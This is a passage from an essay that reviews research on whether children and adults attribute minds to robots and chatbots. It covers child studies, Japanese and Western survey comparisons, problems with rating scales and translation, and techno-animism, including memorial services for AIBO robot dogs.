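A statistical analysis suggested that the robot's disclosure reduced closeness and trust partly by making children anthropomorphise it less. A University of Amsterdam summary (2021) of van Straten's doctoral research reported that children may see a robot as a potential friend whatever they know about how it works. The disclosure findings suggest that they do so with less enthusiasm if the robot itself points out what it lacks.

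The robot's statement is also the opposite of what Robovie said in Kahn's study, when it told children that it was scared of the closet. A child who believes whatever a robot says about itself would think that Robovie felt fear and that this robot didn't. The child wouldn't have learned from either robot how to judge one that doesn't mention its feelings.

### Lessons in artificial intelligence

Coding and AI lessons teach children how machines work without necessarily telling them what to conclude about minds. In *A is for Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Park and Breazeal (2019) taught 80 preschool children aged four to six in the Boston area. The children built robots from LEGO and a smartphone, and spent ten to fifteen minutes on each of three activities. They taught the robot the rules of rock-paper-scissors, sorted foods into healthy and unhealthy so that it could classify other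 foods, and had it remix a tune.

The children's median score on a test of the material was 70 per cent. Those who understood the robots best were the most inclined to see them as people. Of the quarter of children with the highest scores, 73 per cent said that robots were more like people than toys, while 53 per cent of the quarter with the lowest scores said they were more like toys.

The lessons may have encouraged this view. The robot talked to the children and explained its reasoning, and the test questions described it as a thinker. For example, children had to say what the robot would play if it thought Sally was about to choose paper. A child had to reason well about the robot's "thoughts" to score well.

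But the link doesn't show that understanding made children see robots as people. The comparison used only answers given after the lessons, so the best learners may already have held that view. Older children scored slightly higher and were much less likely to call robots toys. Across all the children, the lessons reliably changed answers to only two of five questions. Fewer children said that robots always follow rules, perhaps because they had heard a robot make up a new tune, and more said that robots are like adults rather than children. The study had no untaught group, and none of the questions were about feelings.

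Lessons for older children seemed to have a different effect. *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change* (Druga and Ko, 2021) describes an after-school course in which 52 children aged 7 to 12 spent four weeks training and programming simple AI systems. They taught a computer to tell funny messages from serious ones and to recognise hand gestures through a webcam. They also enjoyed fooling it, for instance with pictures of dogs in sunglasses.

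Before and after the course, the children answered questions about Alexa and two small robots, Jibo and Cozmo. They became less likely to say that a device would remember them. They also became less likely to call it friendly, but this change was not statistically significant after Druga and Ko corrected for testing several questions at once. The children's views on whether the device was smart, understood them or cared about them did not change reliably.

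Even the change about memory is hard to interpret. One eight-year-old said that a robot has a lot of things programmed into it and so "doesn't have to remember them". He accepted that the robot stored information but didn't count that as remembering. Another child discussed how Jibo had learned to recognise faces, so saying that Jibo wouldn't remember anyone could have been a mistake.

This study also had no untaught group, so four weeks of playing with Alexa, rather than the lessons, might have made the children more sceptical. The children also discussed the questions with one another, and some adopted their friends' explanations. The researchers regularly asked them why the programs behaved as they did, which could have suggested that technical answers were correct. Snow prevented the researchers from collecting final answers at one of the four sites.

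### From one robot to another

A child who has learned a general rule about machines should apply it to machines they haven't studied. The most direct test of this comes from Israel. In *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?* (2007), Sharona Levy and David Mioduser describe working individually with six kindergarten children over five sessions. The children learned to control a small robot with sensors by choosing rules for it, such as what it should do when it detected light.

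When children watched a robot do something complicated, they tended to use psychological language, such as saying that it wanted to go to the light. In *Making Sense by Building Sense* (2010), Mioduser and Levy report that children explained the behaviour more mechanically when they had constructed it themselves. But according to Williams and colleagues, the children went back to psychological explanations when they described robots they had not programmed. They had apparently learned about their own robot rather than about robots in general.

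Six children are too few to establish much, and the result can be read another way. From the start, the children had used technical language when a robot's behaviour was simple and added psychological language when it involved more rules. They may have talked about what a robot wanted whenever they couldn't work out its rules. This fits Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's suggestion that people anthropomorphise partly to predict behaviour. On this reading, the children used the only description they had for unfamiliar robots, rather than reverting to an old belief about them.

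Children may also see the machine in a lesson as a different kind of thing from other machines. After building and training a robot, a six-year-old called Jane told Williams and colleagues that such robots were toys, and that "the only real robots are in movies". She would have had no reason to apply what she had learned about her own robot to the ones she considered real.

Programming lessons often have narrow effects in other ways too. *When a child meets a robot* (Peretti, 2021) describes three one-hour sessions in which twenty Italian four-year-olds learned to steer a floor robot called Cubetto by arranging coloured cards. They improved more at this than twenty children still waiting for the course, but not at putting pictures from a story in order or at a test of spatial reasoning. The study didn't measure whether they thought Cubetto had a mind, but a course that didn't improve children's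 ordering of pictures seems unlikely to have changed their view of all machines.

In the Dutch experiment, the experimenter made general statements about robots and machines, such as that machines don't like or dislike anything, but the children answered questions only about Nao. A few more questions about Alexa or an unfamiliar robot would have shown whether they applied what they had heard to other machines.

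### Experience and parents

Children also learn about robots outside lessons, from toys, museums and relatives. Mioduser and Levy describe a study by Bernstein and Crowley (2008) in which children with more experience of robots, such as building one or visiting an exhibit, tended to see a robot as an intelligent artefact with intellectual abilities but only some psychological ones. This is close to how adults judged Drew, as having agency but not feeling. If experience caused this pattern, it made children's attributions more selective rather than simply reducing them.

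But children who visit these exhibits may already be unusually interested in robots, or have parents who talk about robots. Flanagan and colleagues found no such link with their rough measure of the technology in a child's home.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear for adults. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that people who used chatbots more attributed more consciousness to them. Using a chatbot may make it seem more conscious, but people who find it lifelike may also choose to use it more. Unlike a survey, an experiment that varies how human a chatbot seems can separate these possibilities. The finding also dates from an early period of chatbot use, so it may not describe people who have since grown used to better ones.

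Parents are another possible influence. Druga, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *How smart are the smart toys?*, showed 30 children aged four to ten and their parents videos of a mouse and the robot Cozmo finding their way through a maze. Parents and children took part separately. In 21 of the 30 pairs, the parent and child chose the same one as smarter, and ten pairs gave very similar reasons.

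Agreement in 21 pairs is only slightly more than the 19 or so expected by chance if three-quarters of parents and three-quarters of children independently favoured the mouse. The researchers also compared intelligence ratings for each video. Parents' and children's ratings were reliably more alike than those of unrelated participants only when the children were aged eight to ten.

Druga and colleagues conclude that parents heavily influence how children see the intelligence of machines by the age of eight. But the study had only ten children in this age group, and the unrelated participants included younger children. The older children may have resembled adults in general rather than their own parents. The researchers asked only about intelligence, so their findings don't show whether children get their views about a robot's feelings from their parents.

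### Children of the 1980s and later

If children learn about machines from the world around them, successive generations should draw the line between minds and machines differently. Sherry Turkle interviewed children about computers and electronic games in the early 1980s, when these were new to most homes. The children Piaget studied had paid most attention to whether things moved by themselves. In *The Second Self* (1984), Turkle reported that the children she met argued instead about psychological questions, such as whether a game knew things or could cheat. Many of them thought feelings set people apart from computers.

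In her later work on smart toys, as Druga and Ko summarise it, Turkle found that children no longer judged machines only by their intelligence, but also asked whether their toys could feel and convey emotions. Children's main criterion seems to have shifted from whether machines can think to whether they can feel. Most of the children who met Robovie in Kahn's study thought it could feel.

But the machines had changed along with the children. An electronic game from 1980 had no face and didn't ask for a hug, so children would respond to it differently than to Robovie even if experience had no effect on how they detect minds.

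Comparisons that use similar objects are more informative. In the 1990s, Scaife and van Duuren found that children's ideas about robots and computers changed considerably between the ages of five and seven. Bernstein and Crowley later asked about similar objects and, according to Mioduser and Levy, did not find comparable age differences. By then, children may have become familiar with intelligent machines at a younger age, but the two teams also asked different children different questions.

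Surveys of adults give some reason to doubt that each generation keeps the view it forms in childhood. Many respondents to Gray, Gray and Wegner's survey were small children when Turkle did her interviews, while the adults who judged Drew were born more than a decade later on average. The two groups grew up with different machines but came to similar views of robots. Both may have come to this view as they got older, or picked it up from a culture where it was already common.

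A better test would be to give today's children an electronic game from 1980 and ask Turkle's questions again. If they judged the same toy differently, the change could not be due to the toy. Researchers would still have to find out whether the children had learned from using newer machines or from hearing other people talk about them.

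## Comparing Japanese and Western adults

Japan has a reputation for loving robots. Writers often contrast Astro Boy, the crime-fighting robot of Japanese comics, with the killer machines of Hollywood films. If people learn from their culture which things have minds, Japanese and Western adults might well disagree about whether robots have them.

Researchers need to show that Japanese and Western adults differ in mind attribution before explaining why, but their studies have often measured different things. Most comparisons of Japan with Western countries have asked whether people like robots or feel comfortable near them, which reveals little on its own about whether they think robots have minds. A person can like a robot without thinking it has a mind, and someone who suspects a robot is conscious might not want it at home for that reason.

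Earlier results may look contradictory partly because people can credit robots with emotions without being fond of them. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) mentions a small survey of six countries in which Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots and Japanese people were somewhere in the middle. In a larger survey, Japanese participants were more likely than Americans or Koreans to assume that robots have humanlike characteristics such as autonomy and emotional capacity.

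### What people say and how fast they sort

MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, compared academic staff at Indiana University in the United States with those at Osaka University in Japan. They suspected that questionnaires alone would give misleading results. Japanese people often see their country as friendly to robots, so someone unsure of their own view might fall back on the popular one. They therefore added two implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort things into categories.

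In one test, participants pressed one key for silhouettes of robots and another for silhouettes of people. They used the same two keys to sort pleasant and unpleasant words. Someone who associates people with pleasant things should be faster when people and pleasant words share a key than when robots and pleasant words do. The score is the difference in average response time between these two pairings, divided by the spread of that person's response times. A second test replaced the words with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects.

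The sample included 479 Americans and 237 Japanese. About half of the Americans were men, compared with 95 per cent of the Japanese, so the fairest comparison is between the men.

| Measure | Japanese men | American men |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experiences with robots, such as reading about or building them | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Prefers people (−3) or robots (3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth towards robots (−5 to 5) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
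| Warmth towards people (−5 to 5) | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Finds people (−3) or robots (3) more threatening | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| Sorting test: links robots rather than people with pleasant words | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Sorting test: links robots rather than people with weapons | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The Japanese men felt slightly warmer towards robots than the Americans did, but they still preferred people. In the test with pleasant words, both groups favoured people to the same extent. Both groups also said people were more threatening than robots, yet they linked weapons more closely with robots, and this link was stronger among the Americans.

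Stated answers differed between countries, but fast responses differed only in the test with weapons. This pattern is weak support for the fixed-tracker hypothesis, because the tests measured whether people link robots with pleasant things or with danger, not whether they see a mind in them. The silhouettes also did not move, look at anyone or reply. MacDorman and colleagues warn that such tests can pick up associations people have absorbed from their culture but don't personally endorse.

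Participants may also have pictured different kinds of robots. Those who said they knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them (1.53) than those who knew at least a little (0.45). MacDorman and colleagues suggest that people who work with robots think of programmable laboratory equipment, while others think of characters from films. A difference between two countries could arise in the same way if people in each country picture different robots.

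*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) compared Japanese and Dutch adults in two online experiments, each with about 160 people. Participants filled in a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots, scored from 14 to 70, and then did sorting tests with photographs of robots, computer-generated characters and people. The human faces came from the participants' own country in the first experiment and from the other country in the second.

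Both nationalities were slightly quicker to link people with good things, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them. They concluded that Japanese people have more positive attitudes when asked, but not when tested implicitly. The claim about attitudes when asked is not very secure. In the first experiment, the Japanese total was 38.0 and the Dutch total 43.6, a difference just short of the usual threshold for reliability. In the second, the totals were 36.3 and 36.1. Japanese participants gave more positive answers to some questions in both experiments, but on different topics, robots with emotions in the first and everyday dealings with robots in the second.

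### Comfort with humanlike robots

Castelo and Sarvary suspected that cultural differences depend on the robot. Many people feel uneasy about robots that look almost human, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Castelo and Sarvary expected this effect to be weaker in Japan, arguing that religious tradition there puts less emphasis on human uniqueness. They ran three online studies in which each person saw a picture of a robot or, in one condition, a human. Participants rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel when interacting with it. The researchers reversed these ratings to get a comfort score from 0 to 10.

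The robots varied widely in how human they looked, according to a database that scores human likeness out of 100. Jibo, a small tabletop robot, scores 1. Kuri, a rounded robot on wheels, scores 23, and the humanoid Pepper scores 42. Nadine, an android with skin and hair, scores 97. The roboticist who designed Nadine modelled it on herself, so in the second study the researchers showed participants the same photograph of her, labelled as a human for some and as a robot for others. In the third study, everyone saw Pepper, but only half read that it could understand and express emotions.

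| Study | What participants saw | Comfort, United States | Comfort, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| 1 | Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| 1 | Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| 2 | Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| 2 | Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| 2 | Woman labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| 2 | Same woman labelled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| 3 | Pepper without emotional abilities | 6.78 | 5.02 |
| 3 | Pepper with emotional abilities | 5.86 | 5.64 |

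Castelo and Sarvary say that Americans are more comfortable than Japanese people with machine-like robots but less comfortable with humanlike ones. Each of their two studies reliably showed only half of this pattern. In the first, with 250 Americans and 143 Japanese, Americans were more comfortable with the machine-like robots Jibo and Kuri, but the difference for the humanlike Nadine could have been due to chance. In the second, with 200 Americans and 193 Japanese, Americans were less comfortable with Nadine and with a woman labelled as a robot, but the two groups did not differ on Kuri.

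The studies agree more closely that a robot's human likeness matters more to Americans than to Japanese people. In the second study, Japanese participants were 1.8 points less comfortable with Nadine than with Kuri, a reliable difference, while Americans were 3.4 points less comfortable. Castelo and Sarvary's summary that human likeness doesn't reduce Japanese comfort is therefore too strong.

Calling the roboticist in the photograph a robot lowered comfort by 3.7 points in the United States and 1.7 in Japan. Her face was the same under both labels, so the drop must have come from people's judgment of what kind of thing she was. Culture can change that judgment under either hypothesis.

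In the third study, with about 200 people from each country, emotional abilities made Americans less comfortable with Pepper and Japanese participants more comfortable. The increase among Japanese participants was barely statistically significant, and only after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. Even then, Japanese participants were no more comfortable with the emotional Pepper than Americans were. The two groups differed most on the Pepper without emotions, with Japanese participants 1.8 points less comfortable than Americans.

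### Mind, soul and consciousness

The third study also asked participants directly, before they saw Pepper, whether robots have a mind, a soul and consciousness. They answered on an 11-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The averages below take the bottom of the scale as 0.

| Do robots have ... | Japan | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mind? | 2.97 | 2.25 | 0.72 |
| a soul? | 2.93 | 0.71 | 2.22 |
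| consciousness? | 3.24 | 1.38 | 1.86 |

All three differences were reliable, but the Japanese averages were still well below the midpoint of 5, so they don't suggest that most Japanese adults believe robots are conscious. The averages also don't show how the answers were distributed. An average of 3 could mean that almost everyone leaned towards no with slight doubts, or that most people said no and a minority were convinced that robots are conscious.

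In 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how likely it was that any AI system already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The mean answer was 16 per cent, but the median was only 5 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures.

Japanese and Western participants differed most on whether robots have a soul, but this gap is the least informative of the three because a thing can have a soul without having a humanlike psychology. The gap for consciousness is better evidence that Japanese participants attributed more mental life to robots. It was more than twice as large as the gap for "mind", which suggests that the two groups disagree more about whether robots feel or are aware than about whether they think.

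A smaller online study found a similar difference. It asked 36 Japanese and 66 German participants to judge pictures of two service robots, one with a plain sensor head and the other with a cartoonish face. On a seven-point scale, the Japanese participants rated the robots' capacity for experience at 2.6 and 3.3, and the Germans rated it at 2.1 and 2.2. The two groups hardly differed in their ratings of agency. Although they attributed more experience to the robots, the Japanese participants considered both less humanlike than the Germans did and were less willing to accept them.

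This combination is a good reason not to measure mind attribution by liking. The finding about experience is tentative, though, because the Japanese answers to the questions about feeling were not very consistent with one another, and there were fewer than twenty Japanese participants per robot on average.

Japanese and Western adults may differ more in how much agency they attribute to other machines. When 500 people in Japan answered Gray, Gray and Wegner's questions about mental capacities, they attributed more agency to a robot and a supercomputer than to an adult human. American respondents to the original survey had attributed only some agency to their robot. But the Japanese survey named a "communication robot" without showing a picture, whereas the original described Kismet, so the two groups may have been judging very different machines.

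How people treat machines could provide evidence that doesn't depend on questionnaires. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), people in Japan and the United States played two economic games in which they chose between self-interest and mutual benefit. Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. The researchers suggest that people in Japan feel as guilty about exploiting a machine as about exploiting a person, according to *Philosophy*, a news release from LMU Munich.

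The games show that Japanese and American players behaved differently towards machines, but not that they disagreed about the machines' minds. Players might feel guilty about exploiting a machine because they think it can suffer, or because they are in the habit of playing fair with any opponent, human or machine.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Differences in mind attribution may help explain differences in attitudes. Two studies of chatbots tested this idea. The first compared 419 students of East Asian descent with 256 of European descent, all at a Canadian university. The second compared 310 adults in Japan, 314 in China and 360 in the United States, who each answered in their own language.

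Participants rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend and a stranger. They then read a friendly exchange of messages between "Participant A" and a partner. The messages were the same for everyone, but the partner was either a chatbot or another person. According to a note, Participant A had felt very emotionally connected to the partner and could imagine a lasting friendship. The participants rated how much they approved of this and how unnerved they felt.

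In the first study, both groups preferred the idea of talking to a friend over a chatbot, but the preference was much weaker among students of East Asian descent. In the second, both Japanese and Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than Americans did. Japanese participants also approved more of the friendship described to them than Americans did, and felt more unnerved by it, whether the partner was a chatbot or a person. In both countries, describing the partner as a chatbot lowered approval by a similar amount and made people more unnerved. Chinese participants approved about equally of friendships with chatbots and with people, so attitudes to chatbots vary within East Asia.

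In the Canadian study, students of East Asian descent who were born in Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot less than those born elsewhere, with averages of 2.56 and 2.83. Growing up in Canada may have changed their attitudes, although families who moved recently may differ in other ways from those who moved a generation ago. Expected enjoyment also doesn't measure whether the students thought the chatbot had a mind.

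In the second study, the researchers measured anthropomorphism with an eight-item questionnaire they wrote about technology. Japanese and Chinese participants scored higher on it than Americans. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in expected enjoyment anthropomorphism could explain.

Mediation analysis here combines the difference in anthropomorphism between countries with the relationship between anthropomorphism and expected enjoyment. In an invented example, Japanese participants score one point higher than Americans on anthropomorphism, and among people from the same country, each extra point of anthropomorphism goes with 0.3 points more expected enjoyment. If Japanese participants' expected enjoyment is 0.5 points higher overall, anthropomorphism statistically accounts for 0.3 of those points (1 × 0.3) and leaves 0.2 unexplained.

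Anthropomorphism accounted for part of the difference between Americans and each of the other two nationalities. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, and the result held when they controlled for people's exposure to advanced technology, so it is unlikely to be a chance finding. It also improves on their first study, in which a general measure of anthropomorphism did not account for the difference. Only a single question about whether robots have consciousness did, and the researchers had picked it out afterwards.

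But the analysis doesn't establish that seeing minds in machines makes people look forward to talking to them. People who like the idea of a chatbot companion may instead come to think that it understands them. Because the analysis relies on correlations, the researchers could have swapped the two measures and found that expected enjoyment accounted for part of the difference in anthropomorphism.

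Other factors could also raise both scores. Loneliness, for example, may make people both anthropomorphise more and want someone to talk to, and some people may give high ratings whatever the question. Researchers can adjust statistically only for factors they have measured, and they can't assign nationality at random.

An experiment that varied how humanlike a chatbot seems could separate these explanations. The closest so far is Castelo and Sarvary's study of the robot Pepper, which randomly varied how Pepper's emotional abilities were described. Americans were less comfortable with Pepper when it was described as having emotions. If the same is true of chatbots, persuading Americans that a chatbot has feelings could make them less eager to talk to it, even if those who already believe this are the most eager.

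### Who takes part and how they use a scale

Nearly all these studies recruited people online, usually through different companies in each country. In Castelo and Sarvary's third study, 80 per cent of the Japanese participants were women, compared with 43 per cent of the Americans. The researchers adjusted for gender and age when they analysed comfort, but apparently not when they reported averages for mind, soul and consciousness. People who answer surveys for small payments may also know more about technology than the general population.

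The studies also lost a larger share of their Japanese participants than of their Western ones. Diana and colleagues obtained complete, usable data from 158 of 280 Dutch participants and 162 of 389 Japanese participants. In the second chatbot study, about 10 per cent of Americans and 29 per cent of Japanese participants failed a question about whether the partner in the messages was a chatbot or a person. The researchers excluded them, which left a more attentive but less typical Japanese sample. The main results held when the researchers included everyone.

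Castelo and Sarvary gave their first survey to Japanese participants in English. People who can and will take a survey in English probably know more than most about American culture, which could make the two countries look more alike. Participants may also have missed the differences between "creeped out", "uneasy" and "unnerved", and so given vaguer answers. The second survey was in Japanese, and human likeness again mattered less to Japanese participants, so language can't be the whole explanation.

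A more persistent problem is that people in different countries may use the same scale differently. Psychologists have long worried that Japanese respondents avoid the ends of rating scales. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in a survey of 176 Germans and 169 Japanese about a cleaning robot in the street. The Japanese answers varied less than the German ones on 19 of the 21 measures, and by about a sixth less on average across all 21. Most of the Japanese averages were also closer to the middle of the scale.

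On a seven-point scale, the Germans accepted the robot slightly more than the Japanese did (5.74 against 5.44) and reported less fear of it (2.21 against 2.77). Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Germans are more ready to tolerate robots. But both Japanese averages are closer to the scale's midpoint of 4. A general preference for moderate answers would make Japanese people seem less accepting and more afraid, even if they felt the same as the Germans.

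The same preference for the midpoint would make Japanese people seem more inclined to attribute minds to robots, because the American averages are near the bottom of the scale. If the Japanese participants in Castelo and Sarvary's third study had the same views as the Americans but placed their answers a sixth closer to the midpoint, their averages would have been about 2.7 for mind, 1.4 for soul and 2.0 for consciousness. This would explain well over half of the gap for mind, but only about a third of the gaps for soul and consciousness. The estimate is rough, because the one-sixth figure comes from a comparison with Germans and because answers can also vary less when people really agree.

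A tendency to give moderate answers can't fully explain the differences in comfort either, because it would pull an average towards the middle of the scale but not past it. In Castelo and Sarvary's second study, the American averages for Nadine and for the woman labelled as a robot were below the midpoint of 5, while the Japanese averages were above it. Japanese participants seem to have really been more comfortable with those two.

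Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Diana and colleagues point out that much of their questionnaire consisted of negative statements about robots, so anyone with this habit would appear hostile to them. On a questionnaire about whether machines have minds, the same person would appear to believe that they do. Researchers could detect the habit by including opposing statements, or by asking the same participants questions that people in both countries should answer alike, such as whether a brick can think.

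The same answers may not reflect the same attitudes. Diana's Dutch participants who answered more negatively about robots also preferred humans more strongly in the sorting test. The Japanese participants' answers and sorting were not related in this way. Diana and colleagues suggest that some Japanese participants may have presented themselves as friendlier to robots than they were, or imagined different robots from the ones in the pictures.

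### Words for the mind

Questions about minds are particularly hard to translate. The usual Japanese word for "mind" in this kind of research is *kokoro*, which Japanese psychologists also use in their term for theory of mind. But *kokoro* also means "heart", and covers feelings and intentions as well as thoughts, while English has separate words for mind and heart. An American asked whether a robot has a mind may therefore think mainly of its intelligence, while a Japanese person asked about its *kokoro* may think of whether it cares about anybody.

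If Americans say robots have a "mind" because robots can calculate, their average will be higher than if the question had been about feeling, which could affect the size of the gap between countries. Americans in Castelo and Sarvary's third study rated robots higher for mind than for consciousness or a soul, while the Japanese averages for all three were within about 0.3 points of one another. The Japanese words may overlap more in meaning, or participants may have given much the same cautious answer to three odd questions in a row.

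Researchers often check a translated survey by having a second person translate it back into the original language, as Castelo and Sarvary did for their second study. This catches mistakes, but it is less useful when a word has no exact equivalent. Translating "mind" as *kokoro* and *kokoro* back as "mind" may both be correct, but the question may still mean something different in each language.

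A word that translates easily can still be tied to different ideas in another culture. In *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska showed people from Japan, Korea, Germany and the United States pictures of a humanoid robot doing everyday things. Participants rated how well mental and mechanical descriptions fitted the robot's behaviour, and whether the robot seemed closer to a human or a machine. They also said how far they accepted that spirits live in places such as the sea and the mountains.

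German and American participants who believed more in such spirits tended to see the robot as more human. Japanese and Korean participants who believed more in them tended instead to prefer mental descriptions of the robot's behaviour, without seeing it as any more human. Spatola and colleagues suggest that Western participants think of a spirit as something human, while East Asian participants connect it with mental capacities in general. If so, people from the two groups may mean different things when they give the same answer about a robot's spirit. The evidence for Japan in particular is thin, because the researchers found only 54 Japanese participants in the week the study was open and combined them with 99 Koreans.

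Researchers can reduce this problem by explaining their terms instead of relying on a single word. Dreksler and colleagues told their American respondents that subjective experience meant experiencing the world from a single point of view, including seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain. Researchers can also ask about particular capacities, as Gray, Gray and Wegner did with hunger, fear and memory. "Can it feel pain?" would be easier to translate than "Does it have a mind?", and a yes would be more likely to mean the same thing in Japan and the United States.

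## Whether animism explains the Japanese results

Japanese adults are more willing than Americans to say that robots have a soul or consciousness, and many writers attribute this to cultural animism. In Shinto, Japan's native religion, rivers, trees and mountains can house *kami*, which are gods or sacred forces. In one Japanese Buddhist teaching, mountains, rivers, grasses and trees share the Buddha's nature. People who grow up with such ideas don't need to make an exception for a robot with a soul, but people raised on the biblical idea that God made humans in his own image and set them over other creatures probably do.

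Kureha (呉羽, 2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese people and robots"), traces the argument to a lecture that Tadao Umesao gave in Kyoto in 1973. Umesao said that as Japan lost its countryside, the gods had begun to live in buildings, machines and tools. He pointed out that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and offered rice cakes to their televisions. Takuji Okuno named this attitude "techno-animism" in 1983, and the American anthropologist Anne Allison later spread the term abroad. Several Japanese roboticists have since used the idea to explain why Japanese people accept robots.

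The explanation fits the finding that Japanese and American adults differ more over whether robots have a soul than over whether they have a mind. Kureha also cites two surveys as support for it. In a 1999 survey, Japanese respondents were more likely than British and Irish students to say that both living and non-living things have life or a spirit. In a 2020 survey, Japanese students were more likely than American students to say that a soul can dwell in an object.

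Kureha objects that supporters of techno-animism often confuse attributing a soul to something with being friendly towards it. Someone who hits a television because the picture is bad treats it as if it were alive, but not kindly. In Japanese folklore, tools that gain souls after long use may put curses on people. Kureha accepts that Japanese people may be more inclined to attribute souls to objects, but finds no good evidence that they are especially friendly to robots in general.

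Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok (2013) tried to defend techno-animism without making claims about what Japanese people privately believe. Gygi explains in *Robot Companions* that they looked for a "cosmogram", a concrete object or practice that gives a society a shared model of the world. They proposed that Shinto provides a model that doesn't divide active persons from passive things as Western thought does. This proposal is harder to refute than a claim about beliefs, but we can infer less from it about mind attribution, because a society could have such a model even if most of its members thought that robots felt nothing.

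Gygi argues that Jensen and Blok chose misleading examples. One was a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama, which they presented as Shinto, although the magazine article that first described it called it a Buddhist monk. The people behind the robot gave a journalist a more practical reason for it, that it never missed an anniversary and performed services for free. Gygi concludes that although Jensen and Blok try to avoid the word "belief", techno-animism remains "a belief about belief", or what outsiders think Japanese people think.

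### Memorial services for robot dogs

In spring 2018, about fifty people gathered at a rural Buddhist temple for a memorial service for 109 AIBOs, robot dogs that Sony had stopped making in 2006. White and Katsuno, in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, describe how the priest, Bungen Ōi, chanted from the Lotus Sutra and walked along the row of robots with prayer beads, freeing their spirits from their mechanical bodies. Afterwards, employees of the repair company A-FUN packed the robots into boxes to use as spare parts for other AIBOs. The company calls its repairs "surgery" and the robots that supply the parts "organ donors".

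Despite this description, the people there may not have believed the robots had souls. Ōi said in his prayer that there is no difference between animate and inanimate objects, but he also regarded AIBO as a simulation of life, and told White that he had come to understand the Buddhist teaching by feeling rather than thinking. Another of their interviewees, a technology consultant called Matsunaga, said he thought his possessions had spirits "because I want to think so". He may have been sincere, but people don't usually explain a belief about what exists by saying they want to believe it.

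White and Katsuno think that anthropologists have been too eager to resolve such contradictions. They say the people they met enjoyed treating AIBO as both artificial and alive, and saw no need to choose. That seems true of Ōi, who laughed a good deal while discussing it. It may not be true of the owners, whom they quote much less. A-FUN's employees outnumbered the owners at the service, and the company had a practical interest in helping customers part with robots it could use.

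Japanese people also hold memorial services for other objects, including worn-out sewing needles and dolls. Gygi has written that people think of the dolls as more than mere things, but not as alive. Such services don't always express affection. Kureha cites the scholar of religion Ikuo Nakamura, who argued that memorials for whales came from fear and awe of nature rather than kindness to animals.

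People can hold an object sacred without expecting it to act. In a story Gygi retells, a statue of the Buddha Amida stepped down from its altar in 1082, joined the priest Eikan as he walked around it, and told him he was slow. Eikan was so astonished that he stopped walking. He would have had little reason to be surprised if he had thought of statues as living things that move and speak.

The behaviour of AIBO owners suggests that their attributions have a different source. Gygi describes fieldwork by the anthropologist Akinori Kubo, who watched one AIBO walk up to a paper screen and push its head through. A developer would have blamed a faulty sensor, but the owner said the robot was mischievous and reckless. When an AIBO failed to recognise some people's voices, it seemed to its owners to dislike them. The owners found AIBO enigmatic, but they did not say it was alive.

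AIBO seemed most like a person to its owners when it did something nobody had asked it to do. According to White and Katsuno, Sony had encouraged this by designing the robot to disobey at times. The owners' reaction doesn't depend on Shinto, and it fits Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's suggestion that people anthropomorphise things partly to predict their behaviour. Gygi notes that Western drivers similarly suspect their cars of malice when the cars break down.

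Religious practice is a poor guide to belief in Japan. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 80 per cent of the population take part in some Shinto practices. But when 1,979 Japanese adults were asked about their religion for *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues), fewer than 3 per cent named Shinto and three-quarters said they had none. Respondents who visited temples and shrines more often were only slightly more likely to believe in gods, spirits or an afterlife. The correlation was 0.15, compared with 0.43 among 1,802 Americans asked the same questions about belief and visits to places of worship.

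### Moral care for robots

Ikari and colleagues wanted to know whether religious values affect how wrong people think it is to harm a robot. They showed participants pictures of three humanoid robots, then thirteen short descriptions of someone mistreating a robot, such as shooting at one in the woods with a pellet gun or making fun of one for drawing badly. Participants rated each act from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable), and the researchers called the result moral care for robots.

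The researchers measured anthropocentrism, the view that human beings are the highest form of life and matter most, with statements such as "Man is the most important species on earth". They measured animism by asking about habits such as pitying an old possession when throwing it away. They combined these answers with those from a standard anthropomorphism questionnaire, which includes questions such as how far the ocean has consciousness.

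The table gives each country's average in standard deviations above or below the average for everyone in the survey. The last two columns show how strongly each measure was associated with moral care within each country. For example, Japanese participants who scored one standard deviation higher on animism scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on moral care, other things being equal. The associations for supernatural belief come from a separate analysis that left out animism and anthropocentrism.

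| Measure | Average, United States | Average, Japan | Link with care, United States | Link with care, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral care for robots | −0.27 | 0.25 | | |
| Animism, including anthropomorphism | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Anthropocentrism | 0.18 | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Supernatural belief | 0.49 | −0.45 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Concern for other people | 0.33 | −0.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
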